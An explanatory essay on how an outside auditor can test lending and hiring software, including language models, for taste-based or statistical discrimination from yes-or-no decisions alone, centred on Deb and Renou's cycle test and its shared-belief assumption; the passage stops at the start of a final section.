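# Testing automated decision systems for discrimination using only their decisions

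## What an auditor who sees only decisions is trying to find out

Lenders and employers now leave many decisions about people partly or wholly to software. A program reads a loan application or a CV and recommends yes or no, and a person may or may not review the recommendation. The law forbids discrimination by race, sex and certain other traits whether a person or a program decides, so somebody has to check, or audit, what the software does. The auditor is often an outsider with very little information. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) gives the example of a credit-approval system. The auditor submits applicants' profiles and sees which ones the system approves, but never sees the model's parameters or training data.

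Economists can't directly observe the reasoning of human decision-makers such as loan officers either, and they have tests that use only choices. Deb and Renou (2021), who had judges, employers and committees in mind, propose one that compares the choices several decision-makers make about the same sequence of cases.

### Scores and cut-offs

A case is one applicant or application that needs a decision. A system is any decision-maker under audit, whether a scoring model, a language model told to answer yes or no, or an employer who uses either. In the usual description, a system estimates the probability that the case will turn out well (the borrower repays, the new hire can do the job) and accepts the case if that estimate, the score, is above a fixed number, the cut-off.

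The cut-off comes from the costs of mistakes. A lending example in scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation of a machine-learning library, puts the cost of refusing a good borrower at 1 and the cost of lending to a bad one at 5. Take an applicant who will repay with probability p. Lending costs the bank 5 × (1 − p) on average, and refusing costs it p. Lending is the cheaper course when p exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. More generally, if L is the cost of a wrong acceptance and R the cost of a wrong rejection,

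cut-off = L / (L + R)

so a lender who minds both errors equally accepts anyone more likely than not to repay, and a lender who fears defaults asks for more. Deb and Renou use the same quantity for people: it is the belief at which a decision-maker is indifferent between yes and no.

Hiring software has a similar structure. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, sketch a pipeline that sorts applicants into job categories, gives each one a score between 0 and 1, and applies a threshold to get a recommendation. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) also treats applicant-tracking software as a score s(x) that either reaches a threshold τ or does not. A language model that answers only yes or no does not output a score. An auditor can still describe its answers using a score and a threshold, but that description may fit badly.

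A system's objective is what it was built or trained to achieve, and it determines what counts as success. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a police force that trains a model on the records of past officers. Some officers are good at making arrests and others at building rapport with the community. If the force picks arrests as the outcome, the model will rank highest those likely to make arrests. The objective also determines how bad each kind of mistake is, and therefore where the cut-off lies.

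The training prior is what a system's training leads it to expect of a case, or of a group, before it reads the particulars. It enters through the score. The economist Edmund Phelps worked out the arithmetic for employers in 1972, and Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, sets it out. Suppose productivity in some group has mean μ and variance σ², and the employer sees only a noisy signal of a worker's productivity, with noise of variance ν². The best estimate is then

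estimate = (σ² × signal + ν² × μ) / (σ² + ν²)

If the signal is precise, ν² is close to zero and the group mean μ has little effect on the estimate. The less precise the signal, the closer the estimate is to μ, so two workers with identical signals get different estimates when their groups have different means.

Something similar happens in language models. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on hiring decisions in 177 occupations, using profiles that stated each candidate's qualifications and demographic traits. The models imposed an extra penalty on female, Black and disabled candidates whose profiles lacked work experience. Overall, though, models that had gone through alignment training, the later stage that adapts a model to human norms, selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and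 Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Models without that stage showed much smaller effects, so training can evidently make a model weigh group membership in a way no employer chose.

### Disparity and discrimination

Suppose a bank approves 60% of applicants from group A and 45% from group B. This difference in results is a disparity, but it does not by itself show discrimination, because the applicants in the two groups may differ in income or debt. Kleinberg and colleagues stress the same point about gaps in hiring rates. A raw gap can also understate the difference in how similar people are treated. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2.2 million police stops in New York. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped and 57% of the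 Black ones, a gap of 13 points. Among pedestrians equally likely to be carrying a weapon, the gap was about 15 points, because the white pedestrians they stopped were, on average, more likely to have one.

Discrimination, as Onuchic defines it, is different treatment of ostensibly equal people because of their group alone. Economists recognise two main ways in which it comes about. (American law has its own pair of terms, disparate treatment and disparate impact, and they do not line up with the economists' pair.)

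Taste-based discrimination means holding one group to a different cut-off at the same estimated probability of success. A bank with the costs above, 5 and 1, has a cut-off of 83%. If it counts a default as costing 9 when the applicant is from group B, its cut-off for that group rises to 90%. When the bank estimates that two applicants, one from each group, both have an 86% chance of repaying, it lends only to the one from group A.

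Statistical discrimination means treating people differently because group membership changes their estimated probability of success. Suppose a second bank requires an 83% chance of repayment from everyone, but its training data lead it to expect 60% of group A and 50% of group B to repay. One applicant from each group submits a file of a kind four times as common among people who repay as among people who default. The odds of repayment rise from 60:40 to 240:40 (an 86% chance) for the applicant from group A, and from 50:50 to 200:50 (an 80% chance) for the applicant from group B. Again, only the applicant from group A meets the 83% requirement and gets the loan.

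| | Estimate, A | Cut-off, A | Estimate, B | Cut-off, B | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste-based | 86% | 83% | 86% | 90% | accept A, reject B |
| Statistical | 86% | 83% | 80% | 83% | accept A, reject B |

An auditor who has only the last column cannot tell the two banks apart. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) show that a continuum of combinations of beliefs and preferences, not just these two, produces the same level of discrimination. They plot the combinations as a curve, similar to an indifference curve in economics.

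The beliefs may also be wrong. If group B repays as often as group A, the second bank should have put its applicant's chance of repaying at 86%, and it has turned away a good customer by mistake. Bohren and colleagues call this inaccurate statistical discrimination. An analyst who assumes that beliefs are accurate will attribute the effect of the mistake to taste. This assumption is common. In Bohren and colleagues' review of economics papers on discrimination from 1990 to 2018, fewer than 7% included inaccurate beliefs in their analysis. Language models also behave in a way that resembles statistical discrimination, but Wang and colleagues leave open whether the beliefs behind that behaviour are true, and no one yet knows.

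Software can meet the definition of "taste" without hostility. A designer may set different cut-offs for different groups on purpose, for instance to even out acceptance rates, or training may produce a difference that nobody intended.

### Revealed preference

Economists infer what people want from what they choose, a method they call revealed preference. A shopper who can afford either apples or pears and takes the apples reveals a preference for apples. If the same shopper can again afford either the next day and takes the pears, no fixed, strict ranking of the two fruits can explain both purchases. An observer can therefore use a record of purchases to infer what the shopper wants, assuming those wants are fixed, and sometimes to refute that assumption.

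In a classic 1967 result, Sydney Afriat showed which records of prices and quantities fit the maximisation of some utility function. Deb and Renou point out that any record that fits an ordinary utility function, one on which a little more of something is always welcome, also fits a concave one, roughly one with diminishing returns. So some features of a chooser can't be inferred from choices, and no amount of shopping data can establish whether a shopper's returns diminish.

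Loan decisions are harder to interpret than choices of fruit, because the lender's information is hidden as well as the lender's preferences. A loan officer who accepts one applicant and rejects a similar one may have changed standards, or may have read something worrying in the second file. With a single decision-maker, the second explanation is always possible. Any record of decisions fits any cut-off if we suppose that the officer's estimate was above it for every accepted applicant and below it for every rejected one. Deb and Renou cite a similar proof by Shmaya and Yariv (2016) that ordinary Bayesian learning can explain any sequence of choices if nothing restricts the information a person receives.

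A test therefore has to constrain the estimates, which Deb and Renou do by comparing decision-makers who have the same evidence on each case. They also have to exclude indifference, because a decision-maker exactly at the cut-off could decide either way every time, and no record of decisions would be evidence against them.

### What an auditor may hold

Auditors vary a good deal in what they can get hold of:

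- Decision logs, which record the cases a system accepted and the cases it rejected, perhaps with a few facts about each applicant.
- The ability to submit cases and see what the system decides. Cen and Alur call this black-box access and consider it the least that any auditor should have, partly because it lets the auditor try cases that have not yet come up.
- Scores, or logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. In experiments by Pitsiorlas and colleagues this extra output cut the number of queries an audit needed for some measures of fairness, and helped little when a disparity lay close to the regulator's limit.
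- Later outcomes, such as whether accepted borrowers repaid. Nobody finds out whether the rejected ones would have.
- Model internals and the records of how a company built the system. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, separate access to a model's weights and inner workings from access to its code, documentation and training data, and argue that both allow far more scrutiny than queries alone.

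The auditor described below has logs of the decisions several systems made on the same cases, or can produce such logs by submitting the cases to the systems. The auditor uses scores and later outcomes only where a particular test needs them, and has no access to the systems' internals.

### The case for looking inside

Testing software only by its decisions borrows a method used on people, which may seem odd because software, unlike a person, keeps its workings in files. Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2019 that algorithms ought to make discrimination easier to prove, and *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) repeated the argument. People lie about their reasons and often do not know them. Even a cooperative hiring manager cannot reliably say how an interview list would have looked if one of the women on it had been a man. With an algorithm,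 an investigator can change that one entry and rerun the program.

An investigator can also ask how the algorithm was built. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", which uses past data to build a screener that predicts a chosen outcome. Once people have chosen the outcome, the available predictors and the training procedure, including its data, the trainer produces the screener mechanically. Any disparity must then come from one of those choices or from differences that already existed outside the system. An outsider with the same data and specifications could repeat the training. If the new screener were much more accurate than the company's, that would suggest the company had built its own badly or rigged it.

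Cen and Alur give an example of how examining a system's objective can help, though it concerns a news feed. Around 2017, one of Facebook's ranking objectives gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which boosted emotional content. The company noticed the problem in 2019, and a whistleblower made it public in 2021. An earlier audit of the objective might have made the company justify the choice or drop it.

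This argument is hard to fault for the systems it describes, but it depends on access to their records. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this. They want the law to make companies store the training data and everything else that went into an algorithm, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. They also confine the argument to algorithms that learn to predict a specified outcome from stored data. A general-purpose language model that picks candidates for interview is very different, since its makers did not train it on one employer's record of good and bad hires, and the files may contain no hiring objective. Wang and colleagues could trace the models' treatment of disability to training data in only one model family, Olmo-3, because no other family in their sample had fully open data.

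Companies also have reasons to refuse. Cen and Alur say the training procedure, including its objective, is arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial system. They also quote California's privacy law, which does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets in a risk assessment. If a company refuses, submitting more cases will not show the auditor what the developers intended.

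The auditor sees only yes-or-no decisions. Each depends on an estimate and a cut-off that the auditor can't see, and either may differ between groups. Can an auditor use a test designed for human decision-makers on such systems, and if so, under what conditions?

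## How the cycle test works

Suppose two employers read the same CVs, and one of them worries more about making a bad hire. The cautious employer will turn down some people the other interviews. But if they agree on how promising each applicant is, the cautious employer should never interview someone the other turns down. Deb and Renou (2021), in *Dynamic Choice and Common Learning*, build a test on this observation. They also prove that no other pattern of yes-or-no decisions can contradict their model, so an auditor need only check for this one.

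### The model

Several decision-makers go through the same cases in the same order and accept or reject each one. Each case has what Deb and Renou call a state, a fact that nobody knows yet and that can take only two values. In hiring, the state is whether the applicant will turn out to be productive. Every decision-maker wants to accept the productive applicants and reject the rest.

The decision-makers also share a belief p, the probability that the applicant is productive. They start with the same expectation, read the same file and draw the same conclusion from it. In the model they do this by Bayes' rule. Let q be the probability before anyone opens the file. If a productive applicant would submit a file like this one with probability a, and an unproductive applicant would do so with probability b, then

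p = (q × a) / (q × a + (1 − q) × b)

The starting point q can depend on earlier cases. In an example from Deb and Renou, an employer sees two successful mid-career applicants from the same degree programme and then expects more of a third applicant from that programme who is just starting out.

The order of the cases matters because of this kind of learning. Suppose two employers have the same cut-off and neither has heard of a certain college. Each finds the first graduate's file just good enough for an interview but a little disappointing, and so turns down the second graduate, whose file is much the same. If the employers read the two files in opposite orders, they make opposite decisions on both applicants, even though they agree about everything. The order makes no difference when employers treat applicants as unrelated.

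Only the cut-off may differ from one decision-maker to the next. It depends on the losses from the two kinds of mistake, through the same formula, L / (L + R), that gave the bank its 83% cut-off in the lending example. If an employer's loss is 3 (L) from a bad hire and 1 (R) from missing a good one, the cut-off is 3/4. For an applicant with a 3/4 chance of being productive, the expected loss is 3 × 1/4 from interviewing and 1 × 3/4 from rejecting, which are equal. This employer interviews an applicant with an 80% chance of being productive and rejects one with a 60% chance. An employer for whom both mistakes are equally bad has a cut-off of 1/2 and interviews both. The two employers disagree only about applicants whose chance is between 1/2 and 3/4, whom the first rejects and the second interviews.

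A record of decisions fits the model if some set of cut-offs and shared beliefs would have produced exactly those decisions. Deb and Renou call such a record "rationalizable".

### Why a cycle contradicts the model

Take two systems, A and B, and two cases:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | accept | reject |
| Case 2 | reject | accept |

This is a cycle. Write p1 and p2 for the shared beliefs about the two cases, and uA and uB for the two cut-offs. System A accepts case 1 and rejects case 2, so

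p1 > uA > p2

System B does the opposite, so

p1 < uB < p2

A's decisions indicate that case 1 is stronger than case 2, while B's indicate the opposite. No values of p1 and p2 can satisfy both conditions, whatever the cut-offs are.

The proof requires only that one belief be larger than the other, so it holds however the systems arrived at their beliefs and however many other cases came between the two cases.

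An auditor can test for a cycle by splitting the discordant cases into those that only A accepts and those that only B accepts, without comparing every case with every other case. The record contains a cycle if and only if both groups have at least one case. For example, A could accept two hundred applicants whom B rejects without producing a cycle, as long as B never accepts anyone whom A rejects.

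### Why a record without cycles always fits

Deb and Renou's Theorem 1 also includes the converse, that if a record contains no cycle, some set of cut-offs and shared beliefs explains it. They prove this by constructing the cut-offs and beliefs, and their small example with three decision-makers is enough to illustrate the steps.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | accept | reject | reject |
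| Case 2 | accept | accept | reject |

Since there is no cycle, one of the two lists of discordant cases is empty for each pair of systems, so one system accepts every case the other accepts. Here A accepts every case B accepts, and B accepts every case C accepts (C accepts none). A therefore also accepts every case C accepts, so the comparisons never conflict and the systems can be ranked from most lenient to strictest.

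Each system then gets a cut-off that respects this order, say 25% for A, 50% for B and 75% for C. The systems that accept a given case all have lower cut-offs than the systems that reject it, so any belief between those two groups of cut-offs fits the decisions. The belief has to lie between 25% and 50% for case 1 and between 50% and 75% for case 2, so 40% and 60% work.

Evidence that would lead a Bayesian to those beliefs is easy to find. If the systems initially assign a 50% probability that the applicant is productive in each case, a file that is one and a half times as common among unproductive applicants as among productive ones lowers the probability to 40%, and a file that is one and a half times as common among productive applicants raises it to 60%.

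The decisions show the order of the cut-offs, with A's the lowest and C's the highest, and the discrimination test later relies on this order. The percentages in this construction are not estimates, because cut-offs of 10%, 11% and 12% would explain the record equally well.

The order also yields predictions. Three systems can decide a third case in eight ways, and four of those would create a cycle: acceptance by B alone, by C alone, by A and C, or by B and C. If an auditor learns that B will reject the case, C must reject it too. But the model can never exclude unanimous acceptance or unanimous rejection, and once the order is complete, further cases do not narrow the predictions.

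Theorem 1 implies that every contradiction shows up in some pair of systems. An auditor with ten systems, for example, only has to check the 45 possible pairs and can skip groups of three or more.

If the auditor knows the cut-offs, perhaps because the companies disclosed them, a single case can contradict the model. A system with a cut-off of 80% cannot accept someone whom a system with a cut-off of 60% rejects if the two share the same belief.

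### What the auditor need not know

An auditor can run this test without knowing the cut-offs, the systems' prior estimates of each applicant, the contents of the files or the applicants' later outcomes. Deb and Renou stress that the groups of men and women in the sample can also differ in size and quality. In a paired-application test, by contrast, the researcher has to make the applications identical apart from the signal of group membership.

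The cycle test needs only one decision from each system on each case. Some other methods in decision theory need the probability that a person would choose each option, which takes many repetitions of the same choice to estimate. Deb and Renou contrast their approach with a 2016 paper by Jay Lu, in which an analyst can work out a person's private information completely, but only after observing choice probabilities from every possible menu of options. The cycle test needs far less data, but it doesn't identify the private information.

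The test also does not check whether anybody follows Bayes' rule. If a record has no cycle, Bayes' rule could always have produced the beliefs that explain it, as in the example with 40% and 60%, so no record can be evidence against Bayesian updating in particular. If a record has a cycle, no other way of forming beliefs will remove the contradiction as long as the systems share those beliefs. This helps with software, because the auditor need not assume that a language model applies Bayes' rule when it processes a CV. The estimates may be badly wrong, as long as they are wrong in the same way for every system.

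The auditor must assume that the systems share a belief. If each system may have private information of any kind, every possible record fits the model, even when all the cut-offs are equal. Deb and Renou obtain a weaker test, but only by restricting how the systems' information may differ.

### Why the test needs at least two systems

A cycle is a pair of opposite disagreements between systems, so a single system's record can't contain one and always fits the model, like that of the lone loan officer. Adding a second system constrains the beliefs the auditor can assume, because whatever p explains A's decision on a case also has to explain B's decision on that case.

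This makes the choice of comparison important. A bank that turns down every applicant from group B passes on its own, since the belief may have been low for all of them. It also passes when compared with a second bank that has the same policy, because the two never disagree. It even passes when compared with a bank that lends to everyone, because that bank accepts every applicant the first one accepts. A cycle appears only if the other bank lends to someone in group B and refuses someone the first bank accepts. So the test can miss the complete exclusion of a group, and an auditor can conclude little about any one system from a clean result without knowing how the comparison systems behave.

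### The six applicants

Deb and Renou illustrate the discrimination test with two employers who each decide whether to interview the same six applicants, three men (m1 to m3) and three women (f1 to f3).

| Applicant | Employer 1 | Employer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| m1 | invites | invites |
| m2 | invites | rejects |
| m3 | rejects | rejects |
| f1 | rejects | rejects |
| f2 | rejects | invites |
| f3 | invites | invites |

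Each employer invites three people out of six, so neither is stricter overall. They agree on four applicants, but only Employer 1 invites m2 and only Employer 2 invites f2, which is a cycle. The full record therefore does not fit the model. Either the employers had different beliefs about some of the applicants, or at least one of them did not apply a single cut-off to everybody.

Among the men, Employer 1 invites m1 and m2, and Employer 2 invites only m1. They disagree only over m2, so there can be no cycle. If they share beliefs about the men, Employer 1 has the lower cut-off for men. Among the women, Employer 2 invites f2 and f3, and Employer 1 invites only f3. They disagree only over f2, so again there can be no cycle. By the same reasoning, Employer 2 has the lower cut-off for women, so the order of the employers' cut-offs is reversed between the groups.

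If employers share the same beliefs, one cut-off per employer cannot explain these decisions, but a separate cut-off for each sex can. Deb and Renou call this suggestive evidence of taste-based discrimination.

It is less clear who is discriminating and against whom. Suppose both employers put m1 and f3 at 90% and m3 and f1 at 20%. Each row below then reproduces all twelve decisions.

| Explanation | Employer 1's cut-offs (men, women) | Employer 2's cut-offs (men, women) | Belief about m2 | Belief about f2 |
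|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Employer 1 treats the sexes differently | 50%, 70% | 60%, 60% | 55% | 65% |
| Only Employer 2 does | 60%, 60% | 70%, 50% | 65% | 55% |
| They favour opposite sexes | 50%, 70% | 70%, 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Both favour men | 50%, 80% | 60%, 70% | 55% | 75% |

In the second row, the only discrimination is against men. In all four rows, Employer 1 favours men more, or women less, than Employer 2 does. The record supports only that comparison, so an auditor who wants to accuse a particular employer needs other evidence.

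### Two inferences from comparing the groups

Deb and Renou note that most field experiments on discrimination try to detect it without finding out where it comes from. They propose running the cycle test on each group separately to tell the two main sources apart.

If neither group's record contains a cycle but the order of the employers' cut-offs differs between the groups, the test indicates taste-based discrimination. This inference assumes that the employers share the same beliefs within each group. An absence of cycles is consistent with that assumption but does not prove it.

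Before concluding that there is a reversal, an auditor should also find a man whom only one employer accepts and a woman whom only the other accepts, as with m2 and f2. Deb and Renou's condition for a reversal allows the two cut-offs to be equal in one group. Read literally, it would cover two employers who make the same decision about every man, while one of them invites an extra woman. That record has no cycle even when the auditor pools the men and women, and one cut-off per employer explains all of it.

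Discrimination may still be present when employers rank in the same order of leniency for both groups. Suppose Employer 1 requires 50% from men and 60% from women, and Employer 2 requires 70% from men and 80% from women. Both hold women to a higher standard, but Employer 1 is more lenient for each group, so there is no reversal and no cycle. The method detects differences between employers, so it cannot detect a bias that all of them share to a similar degree.

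For statistical discrimination, Deb and Renou look for a different pattern, in which the favoured group has no cycles and the disadvantaged group has at least one. A separate cut-off for women cannot explain a cycle among them, because no fixed cut-off can produce one. At least two employers must then hold different beliefs about some of these women, although the record is consistent with shared beliefs about the men.

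Statistical discrimination could cause a cycle among women if, for example, Employer 1 expects less of women with a career gap and Employer 2 expects less of women who have changed jobs often. Neither holds these things against men. Employer 1 might then turn down a woman with a career gap and invite a woman with many past jobs, while Employer 2 makes the opposite decisions about the same two women. An employer who simply expected less of every woman would still rank the women in the same order and cause no cycle among them, so this pattern reveals only some kinds of statistical discrimination.

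Deb and Renou call this evidence "not fully conclusive". The employers may have had different expectations before they read the files, or they may have read the same file differently, and the basic test cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the inference is right, the test shows that at least one of the pair discriminates, but not which one. A record with no cycles does not rule out discrimination, since every employer may be discriminating statistically in the same way and so have the same beliefs.

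They also doubt that ordinary hiring records are suitable, because applications to several employers often arrive together, each employer reads them in its own order, and a researcher usually can't find out the order. They suggest an experiment instead, in which the researcher sends fictitious applications in rounds and waits for all the decisions on one round before sending the next.

### Other kinds of decision

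Many systems have more than two possible answers. A recruiter may reject an application, hold it for later or offer an interview. Deb and Renou's Theorem 2 covers any number of answers, provided every system ranks them in the same order from least to most favourable. Each system then has a cut-off between each pair of neighbouring answers. A cycle now means that A gives case 1 a more favourable answer than case 2, while B gives case 2 a more favourable answer than case 1. As before, a record fits the model if and only if it has no cycle.

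Keeping the extra options can expose contradictions that a yes-or-no summary would hide:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | hold | reject |
| B | hold | interview |

Case 1 is stronger according to A's answers, and case 2 is stronger according to B's, so this is a cycle. The auditor would have missed it by recording only whether each system offered an interview, because A offered one in neither case. The auditor would also have missed it by recording only whether each system rejected the applicant, because B rejected neither.

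The baseline model assumes that every decision-maker wants to accept the good cases, but some may want the opposite. For example, a lender that earns most of its money from late fees may prefer to accept borrowers who are unlikely to repay on time. Deb and Renou handle this in their Corollary 1 by swapping yes and no in such a decision-maker's answers, then looking for cycles as usual. An auditor who does not know which systems are of this kind tries every combination of swaps. The record contradicts the wider model, which allows both kinds of decision-maker, only if a cycle remains in every combination.

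With two systems, this happens only when the record contains all four possible results: a case that only A accepts, one that only B accepts, one that both accept and one that both reject. The six applicants include all four (m2, f2, m1 and m3, in that order), so the contradiction in that example holds even if one of the employers was trying to hire unproductive staff.

Productivity and repayment are often matters of degree, and Deb and Renou end with a version of the model in which the state can take any value between 0 and 1. Each decision-maker accepts when the expected value of the state is above their own cut-off. The expected value replaces the probability p, and the result about cycles stays the same.

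The test carries over because all the decision-makers still care about the same single number. With more than two states they might not, and Deb and Renou say that the link between choices and beliefs can then become much more complex. For example, suppose two lenders agree completely about two borrowers. The first borrower will certainly repay 80% of the loan. The second has a 60% chance of repaying everything and a 40% chance of repaying nothing. Lender A accepts anyone expected to repay more than 70% on average, and lender B accepts anyone with a better than even chance of repaying in full. Lender A therefore takes only the first borrower, and lender B takes only the second. These decisions form a cycle because the lenders have different objectives, even though neither discriminates and both have the same information. Two pieces of software from different companies could easily differ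 in this way.

### Publication and use

The test has had little scrutiny. Deb and Renou released the paper in May 2021 through the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, and revised it that September. EconPapers' *Details about Rahul Deb*, a list of Deb's publications, showed no journal version in November 2026, and Renou's *Work in Progress* page (2026) lists the paper as unfinished. The proofs are short enough for a reader to check, so the lack of a journal version matters less for the theorems than it would for an empirical finding.

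Nobody seems to have applied the test to data on discrimination. IDEAS, an index of economics research, lists three papers that cite Deb and Renou, and judging by their titles, all three are about the theory of choice or information. Deb and Renou's later paper, *Which Wage Distributions are Consistent with Statistical Discrimination?*, shows that the wages of two groups with the same observable characteristics fit a general model of statistical discrimination if and only if neither distribution dominates the other, which roughly means that neither group is ahead all the way along the pay scale. An auditor who sees only acceptances and rejections cannot use that test.

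Human decision-makers are hard to test partly because they seldom decide the same case twice. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) uses the example of a patent office, where each application goes to one examiner and nobody learns what a second examiner would have done. This obstacle is much smaller with software, because an auditor with permission to submit cases can send the same application to every system.

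Courts with several judges are an exception, and they provide the closest thing to a test of the method. In *Monotonicity among Judges*, Sigstad (2026) studied panels whose members all voted on the same cases. Sigstad ranked the judges on each panel by how often they voted with the prosecution, then looked for cases in which a more lenient judge voted with the prosecution and a stricter one did not. Any such case is part of a cycle, because the stricter judge can rank higher only if the reverse happened in some other case.

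According to BI Norwegian Business School's research summary *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026), this happened in 35% of the cases on which judges disagreed at the São Paulo Appeal Court, 49% at Brazil's Superior Court and 42% at the US Supreme Court. The rates are this high partly because a panel contains many pairs of judges (36 on a court of nine), and one reversed pair is enough for a case to count. But cycles also occur within ordinary pairs. Sigstad gives the example of two São Paulo judges, Castro and Coelho, who sat together on 59 cases. Coelho was stricter in 14% of them (about eight cases) and Castro in 3% (about two). Each of the eight forms a cycle with each of the two, which makes sixteen cycles.

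These judges were not studied for discrimination, and much of the pattern has an innocent explanation. BI Norwegian Business School points out that a judge who is tough on drug offences may be lenient towards white-collar crime. A cycle in a pooled record is therefore weak evidence of discrimination, since people who hear the same case often produce one for other reasons. Comparing the groups only partly solves this problem. If most drug cases involve defendants of one race and most fraud cases involve defendants of another, a judge with different standards for drugs and fraud could appear to have different standards for each race.

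The same data suggest that cycles are less likely when decision-makers differ greatly in strictness. When Sigstad compared only the strictest and the most lenient judge on each panel, the lenient judge voted more harshly than the strict one in just 4.3% of cases in São Paulo, 2.6% at the Superior Court and 1.1% at the Supreme Court. Two systems with very different cut-offs will likewise tend to disagree in one direction, even if one treats the groups somewhat differently. An auditor is therefore more likely to detect discrimination by comparing systems that are about equally strict.

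## Checking that the systems share information

A cycle contradicts Deb and Renou's model only because they assume that the systems hold the same belief about each case. They call this perhaps their strongest assumption. Without it, any record fits the model, even one with cycles. The auditor therefore needs a reason to think the systems' beliefs are related, and has to know how closely.

### Agreeing only on the direction of the news

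Deb and Renou ask how much of the test still works if each piece of evidence moves everyone's belief in the same direction, but not by the same amount. They call such evidence "co-monotone". For example, two lenders may both treat a missed payment as bad news, but one lowers its estimate by 5 points and the other by 30.

Their Theorem 3 applies when the state does not change, so every decision concerns the same unknown fact. Suppose two lenders decide each month whether to keep one borrower's credit line open. In March, lender A says yes and lender B says no, and in April they swap. A's estimate has fallen and B's has risen, but April's news cannot have been both bad and good. According to Theorem 3, a record fits this weaker model if and only if it has no cycle between two consecutive periods.

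A cycle with a gap in it is allowed. In the example below, both lenders have a cut-off of 50%.

| | A's estimate | A's decision | B's estimate | B's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 60% | yes | 40% | no |
| April, after good news | 65% | yes | 80% | yes |
| May, after bad news | 45% | no | 70% | yes |

March and May form a cycle. The lenders always agree on whether the news is good, but B reacts more strongly to April's news and A to May's. The auditor also can no longer rank the cut-offs, because Deb and Renou prove that a record that passes this weaker test is consistent with any set of cut-offs. Their method for detecting taste-based discrimination compares that ranking between groups, so it no longer works.

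Job and loan applications are harder still to test, because each applicant is a new state. Whether one borrower will repay is a separate fact from whether the next will. Theorem 4 shows that if the state can change between periods, requiring co-monotone evidence rules out no table of decisions. In Deb and Renou's proof, every system starts each file with the same low expectation, below every cut-off, and every file raises that expectation. For example, if the expectation starts at 20% and every cut-off is 50%, a system that accepted the applicant rose to 70%, and one that rejected the applicant rose only to 30%. The systems' expectations all rise with every file, but any table of decisions can still result.

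Sending every system the same file does not solve this problem. Deb and Renou point out that their results also hold if everyone sees the same signal but disagrees about how likely a good or a bad applicant is to produce it. So the test does not cover, for example, two models that receive the same CV, showing that the applicant left a job after four months, but give that fact very different weights.

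An auditor could return to the setting of Theorem 3 by experimenting with a single applicant. The auditor would submit a short file, then the same file with a reference added, then the same file with a career gap added as well. A cycle between two consecutive versions would show that one system counts the new item in the applicant's favour and another counts it against. This would be a useful check on how the systems use evidence, but it could not show whether their cut-offs differ between men and women.

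### A common ranking is enough

The systems' scores can differ, however, as long as they give a common ranking of applicants. Suppose system A gives three applicants scores of 30%, 50% and 70%, and system B gives them 10%, 20% and 90%. Both systems put the applicants in the same order, so the auditor can replace the scores with the positions 1, 2 and 3, and each cut-off then falls somewhere on that scale. If the systems have a common ranking and fixed cut-offs, the record cannot contain a cycle. Conversely, by Theorem 1, any record without a cycle fits some common ranking.

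Some differences between systems don't change how they rank applicants. Deb and Renou describe people who overreact or underreact to evidence using a rule they trace to a 1980 paper by Grether. It raises the two likelihoods in Bayes' rule to a power β, which is above 1 for someone who overreacts. If β is the same for every file and the system starts with the same expectation for every applicant, overreaction spreads the scores out without changing their order. The order can change if a system overreacts to some files and not to others.

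Different training priors can also be harmless. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

odds after reading the file = prior odds × (a / b)

where a and b are, as before, the probabilities that a productive and an unproductive applicant would submit such a file. A system that expects less of everybody has lower prior odds, which lower every applicant's odds in the same proportion and leave the order as it was.

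A prior that depends on the applicant's group is a bigger problem. In another version of the six-applicant example, both employers have a cut-off of 60% for men and women alike. Employer 1 expects 50% of men and 40% of women to be productive, and Employer 2 expects the reverse. The files of m2 and f2 are each twice as common among productive applicants as among unproductive ones.

| | Employer 1 | Employer 2 |
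|---|---|---|
| m2 | 50% rises to 67%, invites | 40% rises to 57%, rejects |
| f2 | 40% rises to 57%, rejects | 50% rises to 67%, invites |

If the files of m1 and f3 are very strong and those of m3 and f1 very weak, all twelve decisions match those in Deb and Renou's example. They call that record suggestive evidence of taste-based discrimination, but here it comes entirely from statistical discrimination. Their inference assumes that the employers share beliefs about the candidates within each group, which these employers do not. An auditor can't detect this by checking for cycles among the men and among the women, because the employers all rank the men in the same order and the women in the same order. To rule out such differences in beliefs, the auditor needs the systems' scores or some knowledge of how their makers built them.

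A cycle within one group is more informative, because separate cut-offs for men and women cannot produce a cycle among the men. Such a cycle means that the systems rank men differently, unless a cut-off moved during the audit or the decisions contain random error. The auditor should look for cycles within each group before comparing the groups. If the favoured group has cycles too, cycles in the other group are poor evidence of statistical discrimination, because the systems evidently differ in how they rank people in general.

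If one system accepts 50% of a set of cases and another accepts 60% of the same set, they must disagree on at least 10% of the cases. With a common ranking they disagree on exactly 10%, because the stricter system accepts nobody whom the other rejects. Any further disagreement comes from cycles. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that two equally lenient decision-makers with a common ranking would therefore have to make identical decisions.

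### Several employers using one score

The test best suits a vendor that gives each applicant one score and lets employers choose their own cut-offs, because the employers then necessarily use the same ranking.

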